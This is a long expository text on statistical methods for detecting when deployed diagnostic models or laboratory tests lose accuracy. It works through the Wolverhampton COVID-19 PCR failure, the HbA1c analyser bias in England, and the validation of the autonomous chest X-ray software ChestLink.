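Suppose each batch contains 50 cases and the top 10% of calibration values start at 0.20. If one set of alternative answers differs from the official answers on 13 of 50 new cases, the maximum disagreement rate is at least 0.26, so the program raises an alarm.

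### What the D3M guarantees require

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of the method, which has two possible diagnoses and searches every model of a given type whose error on the original patients is below a set limit. They assume that the same findings still lead to the same diagnosis, which excludes the case of the two hospitals.

If the true diagnostic rule is among the models searched, its disagreement with the deployed model equals the deployed model's error rate. This disagreement therefore rises when errors rise. But D3M monitors the largest disagreement, which may come from another model and may not rise. For example, the error rate could increase from 5% to 8% while the largest disagreement falls from 10% to 9%. Nguyen and colleagues show that in such cases the detection rate is about as low as the false alarm rate, however many cases the hospital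 collects. A more accurate original model makes this problem less likely.

The proof is weaker in the other direction. Concluding that accuracy has fallen requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new populations. But an inequality in the same proof limits the rise to once that distance, so the condition cannot be met when the populations differ. An alarm may therefore mean only that the patients are unfamiliar, even if the model still diagnoses them correctly.

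The limit on D3M's false alarm rate is the chosen 10% plus a term that shrinks with more training cases and grows with a measure of the models' flexibility. With 10,000 training cases and an error margin of 5 percentage points, the term is small only if that measure is below about 25, ignoring constants. A large neural network would far exceed that, so in practice the false alarm rate depends on calibration and testing.

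### What D3M detected

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on several data sets where the model was known to perform worse on the new cases. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. For cancer in lymph nodes, they used tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 cases | Heart disease, 50 cases | Lymph nodes, 10 cases | Lymph nodes, 50 cases |
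|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| Classifier that tries to tell new cases from old | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 13% | 46% | 16% | 87% |

D3M detected the change in lymph node tissue slides with very few cases. Its results for heart disease were erratic. The detection rate was 25% with 20 cases, lower than with 10, and with 50 cases it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. With 200 cases, the rate reached 99% for heart disease and 100% for the lymph node slides.

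These figures probably overstate what a hospital could expect. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected deterioration, but a hospital cannot tune a monitor on a failure that has not yet happened. They also counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs.

A larger test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. In a second experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then applied to increasing numbers of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance fell, and every method tested raised an alarm.

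The first result is useful because many drift alarms react to harmless changes. The second is less informative because a simple check of patients' ages would have shown the change. Counting deaths would also have revealed it within two weeks, because 200 patients would include about 2 deaths in the younger group and 16 in the older one. None of these experiments deliberately introduced the failure that D3M's assumptions exclude, in which the same findings come to mean something different.

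### Checking reviewed cases continually

A service that reviews even a few randomly chosen cases can detect a change in what the findings mean. Its staff will want to check the results as they arrive, but an ordinary statistical test is valid only if they run it once, on a sample whose size they chose in advance. If they test a growing sample ten times at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with each further test.

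Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that allows unlimited looks. Staff first calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate from reviewed cases collected before release. As they review new cases, they update a lower limit on the average error rate since release. The alarm rule is:

lower limit since release > upper limit before release + tolerance

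The lower limit is set low enough to remain valid across all repeated checks. If the average error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that staff choose. The test requires no assumptions about how patients or diseases change, and it can use diagnoses that arrive late.

A test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 is a simpler example of the principle. Suppose a service wants to know if its miss rate has risen from 0.2% to 2%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies the score by 10 for each miss and by 0.982 for each correct negative, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of the finding at the 2% rate divided by its probability at the 0.2% rate, which is 2%/0.2% = 10 for a miss and 98%/99.8% = 0.982 for a correct negative.

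As long as the miss rate is no higher than 0.2%, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Two misses in the first 90 reviews would set off the alarm, as would three in the first 217. If the rate has risen to 2%, the alarm comes after about 140 reviews on average. By then, a service that reviews 5% of its cleared cases would have released about 2,800 results, with about 50 more misses than normal.

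Wald's test requires the normal miss rate to be known in advance, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows for uncertainty about it, which can be large when misses are rare. If reviewers found 2 misses in 1,000 cases before release, the normal rate could have been as high as about 0.6%, so their test has to show that the new rate is above 0.6%.

A long period without problems also slows detection. If a service has a miss rate of 0.2% for 100 weeks and then 2% for 10 weeks, its average since release is still below 0.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms. For that average to be at least 20 years with weekly steps, each test must have a false alarm probability of about 0.1%.

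Their experiments also show why it helps to measure errors directly. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on images that were blurred, shifted or marked with zigzags. Only a small sideways shift consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although to a person it seems the least serious of these changes.

### Correcting the model's estimates with a small audit

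Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines model-based estimates for many cases with reviews of a few. It uses the reviewed cases to measure how wrong the estimates are:

corrected miss rate = average estimate for unreviewed cases + average of (true result − estimate) for reviewed cases

Here the true result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct negative. In the example of 1,000 cleared cases, suppose reviewers re-examine a random 200 and find 4 misses. The stated risks imply 0.4 misses in that group, so the correction is 3.6/200, or 1.8 percentage points. Adding it to the stated 0.2% gives 2%, or 20 misses among the 1,000 cases. If the reviewers had recognised only one of the 4 misses, the corrected rate would have been 0.5%, so the method still depends on reviewers recognising misses.

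The reviewed sample alone also gives 4 out of 200, or 2%. Combining the two sources helps only if the estimates tend to be higher for the cases that really are misses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give a formula for how much weight to put on the estimates. With that weight, the gain is:

share of reviews saved = correlation² / (1 + reviewed cases / unreviewed cases)

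Suppose a second program marks 30 of the 1,000 cleared cases as suspicious, including 10 of the 20 misses. The correlation between its marks and the real misses is 0.39. With 15 unreviewed cases for each reviewed one, the service could get the same precision with about 15% fewer reviews. Having reviewers look at the 30 marked cases would probably help patients more than using the marks to reduce the number of reviews.

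If the estimates are unrelated to the misses, the best weight is zero and the method becomes an ordinary audit. Poor estimates therefore do not bias the result, as long as the service selects the cases for review at random.

Zhang and colleagues combined this correction with the continual test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, their monitor received one reviewed case and 15 unreviewed ones. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to images. In another, they gave a language model harder questions from sets that included medical ones.

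| Experiment | Step at which errors passed the limit | Alarm with reviewed cases only | Alarm with both kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The unreviewed cases shortened the delay by 20% for the images and 12% for the questions. When the much stronger GPT-4.1 supplied the estimates for the questions, the alarm came at about step 450. A monitor that used only unreviewed images raised no alarm during the experiment.

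These experiments show a modest gain over using reviewed cases alone, but under easier conditions than a clinical service would face. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and errors in the experiments were far more common than missed disease is among cleared patients.

### Separate tests for data change and lost accuracy

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as two separate questions, each with its own statistical test. The first test asks if the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. The second asks if performance has fallen by more than a clinically acceptable amount:

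performance before release − performance now > acceptable loss

Separate tests make staff less likely to mistake a harmless change for a failure or to treat stable inputs as proof of accuracy. Each test also has a stated false-alarm rate, which Dolin and colleagues consider important for regulators.

A performance test can compare the model with its own earlier results or with a fixed minimum. If sensitivity falls from 97% to 91%, the model fails a test that allows a loss of 5 percentage points but passes one that requires at least 90%. A further test covers which cases the model gets wrong, because the average can stay the same while performance declines in one group of patients and improves in another.

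Dolin and colleagues considered three alternatives. Models that keep learning after release can adapt quickly, but they need frequent reference diagnoses, and auditors can struggle to tell which version produced a result. Bayesian change-point methods estimate when a change occurred, but they rely on prior assumptions that hospitals rarely have good data to support. Conformal methods, which monitor how unusual new cases are, do not distinguish a change in patients from a change in what the findings mean.

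In the proposed sequence, staff test performance only after a data test has found a change, so a failure missed by either test goes undetected. If each test detects a real failure 80% of the time and the two are independent, together they detect only 64% of failures. The first stage includes a test for a change in what the findings mean, but that test, like the performance test, needs reference diagnoses. In the example of the two hospitals, a service that skips it for lack of diagnoses would never reach the performance test.

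Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test performance directly and ignore harmless changes in the data. This suits automated release better, because a random audit already supplies the diagnoses required for the test. A separate test for changes in the data can run alongside it to help staff find the cause of an alarm.

Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of reference diagnoses is unsolved. They suggest using substitutes such as billing codes or earlier outcomes, though these can also become less reliable, and reviewing the cases where the model is least certain. For released negatives, this review would overlook cases the model confidently missed unless the service also reviewed some at random.

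## Laboratory failures that ran for weeks or months, 2021 to 2026

Most of the detection delays given so far come from calculations or from experiments in which researchers added an error to old results. Real failures can take much longer to find, because someone also has to notice the signal, believe it and have the authority to stop the work. Two failures in England are unusually well documented. In 2021 a COVID-19 laboratory reported negative results to infected people for almost six weeks. In 2024 one type of analyser gave results that were slightly too high in a blood test for diabetes, and the effects lasted well into 2025.

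### A wrong threshold in Wolverhampton

In autumn 2021, people in England who tested positive for COVID-19 on a rapid test took a laboratory PCR test to confirm the result. PCR (polymerase chain reaction) detects the virus's genetic material. Anyone with a positive PCR result had to isolate. An infectious person who got a false negative was therefore told that it was safe to go back to school or work.

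NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing service, sent some of these samples to a Wolverhampton laboratory run by a private company, Immensa Health Clinic. The laboratory started work on a new contract on 2 September. Immensa's staff had incorrectly set the threshold for how much virus the PCR equipment counted as positive. The fullest account is the *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* (2022), by a panel under Richard Gleave of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). UKHSA had absorbed the testing service on 1 October 2021, so it was largely investigating itself, although the panel had two outside advisers and none of its members had worked on the testing programme.

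Between 2 September and 12 October the laboratory tested 417,000 samples and reported about 9,000 positives. UKHSA first estimated that there should have been about 52,000 positives, which would mean 43,000 false negatives, and later lowered its estimate of false negatives to about 39,000. It estimated the false negatives by subtracting the positives the laboratory reported from the number it expected other laboratories to have found in the same samples.

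By the later estimate, the laboratory found less than a fifth of the positives, and almost one in ten of its negative results was wrong. If staff had sent 50 randomly chosen negative samples to another laboratory each day, they could have expected about five to come back positive. The testing service had a scheme in which laboratories exchanged test samples, but it is unclear from the records whether Immensa took part.

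Checks before the contract began had not revealed the fault. In a document dated 26 August, Immensa reported that its test agreed perfectly with two others. The panel could not tell whether those checks were too insensitive to reveal a wrong threshold or whether someone changed the threshold afterwards. Such a check could miss a wrong threshold if the samples contained a lot of virus.

### Forty days of warnings

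The first warning came six days after the laboratory started, from a school in Bristol where 60 of the 62 people with positive rapid tests then had negative PCR results.

| Date in 2021 | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | A regional health team logs the Bristol results as a local incident | 6 |
| 13 September | An email from Swindon's local authority reports the same pattern | 11 |
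| 16 September | The national COVID-19 telephone line discusses a rise in similar calls with the testing service | 14 |
| 22 September | The testing service registers a formal incident | 20 |
| 24 September | The service advises people to act on the PCR result | 22 |
| 30 September | A review finds two people whose negative Immensa result another laboratory contradicted | 28 |
| 7 October | Epidemiologists show that the conflicting results cluster in certain regions, especially the South West | 35 |
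| 8 October | Senior staff ask for the positivity rate of each laboratory | 36 |
| 12 October | UKHSA suspends testing at Wolverhampton | 40 |

Nobody asked for the comparison between laboratories for the first 36 days. Once senior staff did, they had the answer in four days, including a weekend.

The review of 30 September covered only 11 people. Seven had a positive rapid test followed by a negative PCR, and two of those seven later tested positive by PCR at another laboratory. Two cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they were direct evidence against the laboratory. The panel found no record of what anyone did with this evidence.

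### What the daily figures contained

The testing service's laboratory operations team emailed a daily report on all the service's laboratories to a wide list of colleagues. For each laboratory, the report gave the share of tests that produced no valid result, the time taken, and the positivity rate. The written commentary covered the first two.

The laboratory handled about 10,000 tests a day. If 12.5% of samples should have been positive, as UKHSA's first estimate implies, chance alone would make the daily rate vary with a standard error of:

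√(0.125 × 0.875 / 10,000) = 0.33 percentage points

The laboratory's average rate was about 2.2%, which was 10.3 percentage points too low. On an average day, that gap equaled about 30 standard errors. By the same calculation, about 100 tests would have been enough for the gap to reach three standard errors, the limit on many control charts.

But the standard error allows only for chance. The laboratory received samples through several channels, including walk-in and drive-in sites for people with symptoms and routine screening of healthy workers and care home staff. Suppose 20% of people with symptoms and 1% of those screened are infected. A laboratory that receives 60% of its samples from people with symptoms should report a rate of 12.4%. If that share falls to 6%, the rate should fall to 2.1%, which is almost exactly what Immensa averaged. The team told the panel that they had not actively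 monitored the rate because changes in this mix regularly caused large swings. Late data uploads added to the confusion.

A service can remove most of this problem by calculating an expected number for each channel from the results of other laboratories:

expected positives = sum over channels of (samples received × positivity rate elsewhere)

At the assumed rates, 6,000 samples from people with symptoms and 4,000 from screening should produce 1,200 + 40 = 1,240 positives in a day. A laboratory that reports 220 has found 18% of the expected number, and the mix of samples cannot explain the gap because the calculation already accounts for it. Regional differences can still mislead, so the service should compare samples from the same area where possible. After the suspension, UKHSA used much the same reasoning to estimate how many positives the laboratory had missed.

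Staff at the Weston-super-Mare testing site had made a simpler version of this comparison. On 22 September they reported that their positivity rate had dropped since their samples began going to Wolverhampton. A change in testing channels could not explain the drop, because people were coming to the same site for the same reasons, though infections in the town might have fallen at the same time. The panel found no evidence that anyone investigated the drop.

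### Spikes that pointed upwards

The "spikes" the panel describes in the laboratory's positivity rate were rises from a rate that was below 1% on most days. The rate reached 6.9% on 11 September and about 4% on 1 October. The longest rise lasted from 23 to 27 September, with daily rates of 3.1%, 17.4%, 9.2%, 18.9% and 10.8%, and the rate was back at 0.4% on 28 September. These figures come from the panel's day-by-day timeline, and two paragraphs in its main text give slightly different dates.

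If the laboratory handled a similar number of samples each day, about two-thirds of all the positives it reported came from those five days. The 2.2% average therefore overstates the rate on ordinary days. On a day when the rate was 0.5% instead of about 12%, the laboratory found only about 4% of the positives. At that rate, two or three of 62 infected people would test positive, which is consistent with the two positive results at the Bristol school.

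On the same assumptions, roughly 16,000 of the 39,000 false negatives came after the testing service had registered its formal incident on 22 September.

The panel did not investigate the cause of the spikes, because the actions of Immensa's staff were outside its terms of reference. The spikes could have come from a batch of samples from a badly affected area or from a temporary change in the settings. Whatever the cause, results on those days were probably closer to normal than results on the days around them.

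The laboratory seems to have used the wrong threshold from the first day of the contract, so a chart comparing its results with its own past would have treated the low positivity rate as normal. The chart would have triggered an alarm on 11 September, when the rate jumped from 0.8% to 6.9%, and staff would then have looked for false positives. Only a comparison with other laboratories, or with a fixed expected rate, can reveal an error that has been present since a service started.

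### Blaming the rapid tests

When a rapid test and a PCR test disagree, either could be wrong. The testing service's public health advisers thought the rapid tests were more likely to be wrong, and the operations centre that handled incidents focused most of its work on them. UKHSA's internal review, which the panel quotes, attributed the delay to a steadfast assumption that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests".

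The assumption had some basis, because PCR was the reference test for COVID-19 and people can misuse a rapid test or receive one from a faulty batch. But a service that always trusts one test over another cannot use disagreements between them to detect that the trusted test has failed. Each of Immensa's false negatives counted as another rapid-test error, so the rapid tests appeared less reliable as the laboratory missed more infected people.

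Sorting the disagreements by laboratory helps show whether the rapid tests or a laboratory is at fault. A faulty batch of rapid tests would produce conflicts at every laboratory that confirmed its results, while a faulty laboratory would produce them whichever batch people had used. On 23 September, a local team proposed that investigators consider the way people took their samples, the rapid tests and the PCR tests as possible causes. UKHSA finally traced the sample barcodes to Wolverhampton on 11 October. Staff had also wanted to match each named person's rapid and PCR results, but this took longer because the records counted as identifiable patient data.

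The evidence was also spread among several teams. The laboratory operations team, which had the positivity rates, met the operations centre once a week but did not routinely attend the centre's daily meetings, and it did not join the discussion of the cause until about 7 October. The operations centre had the complaints, which were among the roughly 8,000 issues and incidents it logged in a typical month. It asked the telephone line to collect more examples but did not ask the local networks, which had many.

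Welsh officials had already raised a concern about the same laboratory in February and March 2021, when it was testing under an earlier contract. They reported an unusually high positivity rate among care home staff without symptoms. The testing service asked Immensa for an explanation and forwarded it to Wales without adding any analysis. The Welsh team sent a more detailed report in April, and neither side could find a reply. The team suspected that the laboratory was reporting too many positives, the opposite of the later error, so the two problems may have been unrelated. Following up the concern would still have got the service into the habit of comparing laboratories.

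Conflicting results exposed the fault only because many people had taken a rapid test before their PCR test. Someone with symptoms who took only a PCR test and got a false negative had no other result to contradict it. If the country had not been using both tests, far fewer people would have complained and the failure might have lasted longer.

The panel concluded that the positivity data could have revealed the fault earlier, though it did not claim that any single improvement would have prevented Immensa's mistake. UKHSA now monitors regional laboratory reports daily and looks for unexplained differences in positivity across the country.

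### A small bias in a diabetes test

The second failure was much smaller for each patient and much harder to detect. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects a person's average blood sugar. In the UK, a result of 48 mmol/mol or more indicates diabetes, and 42 to 47 indicates a raised risk (non-diabetic hyperglycaemia, or prediabetes). Some hospital laboratories measured HbA1c with Trinity Biotech's Premier Hb9210 analyser.

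The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, dates the first report of a positive bias to April 2024. According to its *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), hospitals and organisers of external quality assessment had reported disagreement between two analysers, calibration problems, and results that were too high, both in external schemes and in patients followed over time.

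*Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* (Freeman, 2026) summarises the three notices that the manufacturer issued between 30 September and 25 October 2024, which described two causes. The first was a guide for the analyser's sampling needle, which could let traces of one sample carry over into the next. The second was the calibrator. Every batch had met the manufacturer's specification, but earlier batches had tended towards the lower limit and recent ones towards the upper limit. Laboratories were more likely to notice the change if their analyser was not in the best condition.

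Batches can therefore all pass and still bias results. Suppose the specification allows an error of 1.5 mmol/mol in either direction. If the old batch made results 1 mmol/mol too low and the new one makes them 1 mmol/mol too high, patients' results rise by 2 mmol/mol when the laboratory changes batches. A manufacturer will miss this if it only tests each batch against the limits, but can see it by plotting successive batches on a control chart. Trinity Biotech promised to improve its statistical control of the values it assigned, and a new calibrator followed in November 2024.

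If the earlier batches made results too low, some people with diabetes would have received a result just under 48. MHRA's advice on recalling patients covers only those newly diagnosed as diabetic or prediabetic, so it would miss anyone falsely reassured by a low result.

### How a bias of 2 units changes diagnoses

A bias of 2 mmol/mol is about 4% of the diabetes cut-off of 48. It would make little difference to a patient with a result of 35 or 70, but it matters because many people have results close to the cut-off. Suppose the true values of the people tested follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6. The cut-off is then 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about 9% of people exceed it. An upward bias of 2 raises the mean to 42, which puts the cut-off 1 standard deviation above it, and about 16% of people then exceed the cut-off.

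| Bias | Share of people at or above 48 | Share of those who would be below 48 without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 0% |
| 1 mmol/mol | 12.2% | 25% |
| 2 mmol/mol | 15.9% | 43% |
| 3 mmol/mol | 20.2% | 55% |

Real results spread further on the high side because many come from people already treated for diabetes, so the example shows the mechanism but not the number of patients affected.

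Repeating a test guards against random error, but it gives little protection against bias if the laboratory uses the same analyser, because the bias affects both results. For a patient whose true value is 47, with random error that has a standard deviation of 1, an unbiased analyser gives a result of 48 or more about 16% of the time, and two in a row 2.5% of the time. If the analyser reads 2 too high, the figures are 84% and 71%.

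A tighter quality limit might not have exposed the bias either. Birmingham Quality, an organiser of external quality assessment, has since adopted an allowable error of 5% for HbA1c, which is 2.4 mmol/mol at the cut-off. A laboratory whose results were always 2 mmol/mol too high could stay within that limit and, in this example, still increase the share of people over the cut-off by three-quarters.

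### Why the bias lasted

In Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), seven specialists who helped investigate the HbA1c bias report that some laboratories compared their results with the average of other users of the same method rather than with values traceable to the international reference, so they could not see a bias that the whole group shared. The specialists say that tracking patients' average result would have revealed the bias months earlier, but very few laboratories did so.

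That claim is plausible. With the mean and standard deviation assumed above, an average of patients' results would detect a shift of 2 mmol/mol after about 80 results. If the standard deviation were twice as large, it would take about 320. The manufacturer's maintenance schedule, every six months or 15,000 injections, implies around 80 samples a day, so detection would take one to four days. An intermittent fault would take longer, and a laboratory that reset its target with each new batch of calibrator could have missed the change altogether. Four of the seven specialists work for organisations that run external quality assessment and two for the trust that first recalled patients, so they know the problem well but are not independent of it.

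Freeman reports that laboratories' own quality control and external schemes had already picked up an "intermittent issue" by mid-April and mid-July 2024. The first contributing cause she lists is that no one was clearly responsible for stopping the test once someone had reported an error to the manufacturer. She also lists poor communication between laboratories, the manufacturer, the regulator and the organisers of external schemes. By 30 September the manufacturer had received eight complaints. A laboratory that sees only its own occasional high results can conclude that its machine needs a service, while someone who sees all eight complaints is more likely to suspect the method.

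The first large recall became public in September 2024. Newton (2024), in *Trust contacting 11,000 patients over blood test result concerns*, reported that Luton and Dunstable University Hospital was contacting 11,000 people. In early spring 2025, the hospital asked a national NHS team to review the evidence, and the team found a problem with the method itself. MHRA published its notice on 22 July 2025, 15 months after the first report, and warned that the bias might still be affecting some laboratories.

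NHS trusts, which run hospitals, did not all give the same dates for the problem. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust told patients that it affected tests from 1 July to 22 November 2024 and blamed the supply of calibrator, whereas MHRA advised doctors to consider everyone newly diagnosed since April 2024. The dates used determine who is retested. A laboratory whose analyser also had carry-over could have released wrong results before or after the period when its calibrators were faulty.

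### What the retests can show

The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reported that at least 55,000 people in England would need another blood test and that 16 hospital trusts used the machines. Freeman says about the same number of people were misdiagnosed, but needing a retest means only that the earlier result might have been wrong.

The hospital in Luton invited more than 11,000 people for retesting, and about 75% came. For 45% of those retested, the new result differed from the old one by more than the allowable error. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients, and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%. If both percentages refer to everyone retested, about 3,500 people at this hospital had a diagnosis that the new test did not support, and most people's diagnoses did not change.

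Even these changes may not all be errors. The retest measures a patient's blood sugar months later, after a diagnosis that may have led to a new diet or treatment. Some people just above a cut-off will also fall below it on a second test by chance. Separating the bias from these effects would require remeasuring the original blood on a sound analyser, or retesting similar patients from laboratories without the fault.

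Treatment can also hide a wrong diagnosis. Vicky Davies, a 36-year-old from Hull, told the BBC that she was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in October 2024 and later took the maximum dose of metformin, which lowers blood sugar. When a test in April 2025 showed that she was not diabetic, she assumed the metformin had worked. Later that month, she learned that the original result might have been wrong. She had suffered stomach problems and dizziness in the meantime. NHS England told the BBC that the risk of clinical harm was low.

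A laboratory can narrow the look-back because a small bias changes the diagnosis only near a cut-off. If the error never exceeded 3 mmol/mol, for example, only people with results from 48 to 50 could have been wrongly diagnosed with diabetes, because anyone with a result of 51 or more would still have reached the cut-off of 48. Family doctors were still dealing with affected patients in August 2025. That month, the hospital trust for Barking, Havering and Redbridge, in east London, issued the third version of its instructions for the doctors, Akinlade's *SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c* (2025).

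### Comparing laboratories through a disease register

Wrong diagnoses show up in records outside the laboratory. The National Diabetes Audit collects records from almost every general practice in England, so it can count new diagnoses at each practice. NHS England told the BBC that diagnoses of type 2 diabetes had risen by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected.

An excess of 4% could easily be mistaken for the effect of better screening or rising obesity. NHS England also said that the fault affected fewer than 10% of its laboratories. If those laboratories served 10% of patients and caused the whole excess, diagnoses among their patients rose by about 40%, which the national total diluted to 4%. Freeman describes a later analysis of NHS records that found an unexpected spike in diagnoses around July and August 2024. When the analysts separated the records by trust and by instrument, the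 spike appeared in results from the Trinity Biotech analyser but not in those from its main alternative, made by Tosoh.

The National Diabetes Audit (2026) published a more systematic comparison in July 2026. It counts people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes or prediabetes in each month from January 2024 to March 2025, and sets each count against the same month a year earlier. It does this separately for practices that used an affected laboratory and for a control group, both nationally and for each regional health board. Comparing the same months removes seasonal variation, and the control group removes national trends. The effect of the analyser can then be estimated as:

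relative rise = (affected practices now / affected practices a year ago) / (control practices now / control practices a year ago)

Suppose practices served by one laboratory diagnosed 200 people last July and 290 this July, while the control practices went from 2,000 to 2,100. The relative rise is 1.45 / 1.05, or 1.38. Without the fault, the affected practices would have diagnosed about 210 people, about 80 fewer than they did. Random variation in the four counts gives the relative rise a standard error of about 10%, so one month of data from one laboratory would show a difference of more than three standard errors.

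The comparison still assumes that no other change was confined to the affected areas. A local testing campaign, for example, would also raise the number of diagnoses there. Analysts can check for this by counting tests as well as diagnoses, because a campaign raises both, while a biased analyser raises the share of results above the diagnostic threshold without raising the number of tests.

A register is also useful for automated release because it can detect missing diagnoses as well as extra ones. If the bias in the earlier example had been 2 units downwards, the share of people at or above 48 would have fallen from 9.1% to 4.8%, and new diagnoses would have almost halved. Hardly any patients or doctors would have complained about a normal result, but a monthly comparison between laboratories would have clearly shown the fall.

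The delay comes from collecting and publishing the data. The National Diabetes Audit (2025) warned in its April 2025 quarterly figures that analyser problems might have raised some results, a year after the first report to the regulator. The detailed analysis appeared another 15 months later, long after hospitals had begun their recalls. A monthly count by laboratory, even an incomplete one, could have given an earlier warning than this analysis, which measures the damage after the fact.

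In *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine*, the specialists (Marrington, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) argue that the gaps go beyond HbA1c. An earlier national review, the Barnes report, proposed a system of quality oversight after variation between laboratories led to other misdiagnoses. The specialists found that the country had put little of it into practice.

### Three other cases

A similar bias appeared in New Zealand in 2025, and doctors found it. Awanui Labs' *HbA1C* explains that the company had replaced one maker's analyser with another's after comparing the two, and expected slightly higher results within the limits set by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia. General practitioners then reported unexpectedly high values in patients they were already monitoring. The company traced the source of the bias and changed its method on 12 July. The doctors had known these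 patients' results for years, so they could compare new results with earlier ones, as a delta check does.

In Málaga in 2026, about 400 bowel-screening results came under suspicion because unusually many were positive. An excess like this is easy to recognise in a small batch. If 5% of tests are normally positive, 400 tests should give about 20 positives, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so 40 would be a strong signal. Each positive also leads to a request for further examination, which gives other staff a chance to notice the excess.

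An Israeli genetic test, also in 2026, was the opposite case. A search of more than 90,000 results found about 100 possible false negatives, or roughly one in 900. If 1% of such tests were normally positive and the laboratory handled 2,500 a month, it would expect 25 positives, give or take 5, and would miss about 3 of them because of the fault. A monthly chart of the positivity rate could not reliably detect that loss. A random audit would need about 2,700 repeat tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. If a test fails only for certain genetic variants, a control sample that carries those variants would be a much quicker check.

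### Who noticed, and what could have been faster

The times in the last column are estimates from the worked examples above, and they assume that someone looks at the figures and acts on them the same day.

| Failure | Who noticed, and by what signal | Time taken | Check that could have been faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tests, Wolverhampton | Local health teams, testing sites and the public saw negative PCR results after positive rapid tests | 6 days to the first log, 20 to a formal incident, 40 to suspension | Positivity compared with other laboratories for the same kind of sample: one day |
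| HbA1c, England | Laboratories, doctors and external schemes saw results that were too high | About 5 months from the first report to the first large public recall, 15 to the regulator's notice | Patients' average result: one to four days. New diagnoses counted by laboratory: about a month |
| HbA1c, New Zealand | General practitioners saw unexpected rises in patients they knew | Corrected on 12 July 2025, after several reports | Patients' average result before and after the change of analyser: a few days |
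| Bowel screening, Málaga | Positives were unusually common | About 400 suspect results | Positivity rate charted for each batch: one batch |

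## AI that clears scans without a radiologist, since 2022

The laboratory errors in England were discovered because patients and doctors had other results that did not match. A patient whose chest X-ray comes back normal usually has nothing to compare it with, so the main safeguard is the person who reads the image. In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, for software that clears chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes the product, ChestLink, as the first approved imaging software to make a diagnosis on its own. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, says the first was IDx-DR, an earlier system that detects diabetic eye disease.

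### How ChestLink issues a report

ChestLink analyses each chest X-ray for findings that a doctor would need to act on. If its confidence that there are none is high enough, it reports the X-ray as normal and sends the report to the hospital's image archive, where the referring doctor can read it. All other X-rays, including many that turn out to be normal, go to a radiologist, so the software never issues a final report of disease.

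European rules classify diagnostic software by the harm a wrong answer could do. Oxipit's ChestLink is in class IIb, which covers software whose errors could cause a serious deterioration in health, rather than class III, which covers errors that could cause death or irreversible harm. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the British consultancy Hardian Health supposes that Oxipit argued that a missed abnormality would not be fatal. Hardian finds this reasonable for outpatients whose X-rays would otherwise wait months for a report, but notes that it is unclear from the public description whether the software is also meant for emergency patients.

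Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends introducing the software to a hospital in three stages. The software first analyses old X-rays to show how many it could clear. It then writes preliminary reports on new X-rays, which hospital and company staff check. In the last stage, it issues final reports, and staff monitor its work through a dashboard and periodic summaries.

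### What the studies measured

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Copenhagen hospitals. Two chest radiologists classified every image without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements. A larger British study, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared ChestLink's results with clinicians' existing reports on 82,761 X-rays. A language-processing program sorted those reports into normal and abnormal.

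| | Copenhagen | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 82,761 |
| Reference | Specialists re-read every image | Clinicians' original reports |
| Normal by the reference | 429 | 37,048 |
| Normal and cleared by ChestLink | 120 (28%) | 9,821 (26.5%) |
| Abnormal but cleared | 10 | 426 |
| Serious abnormalities among those | 1 | 15 |

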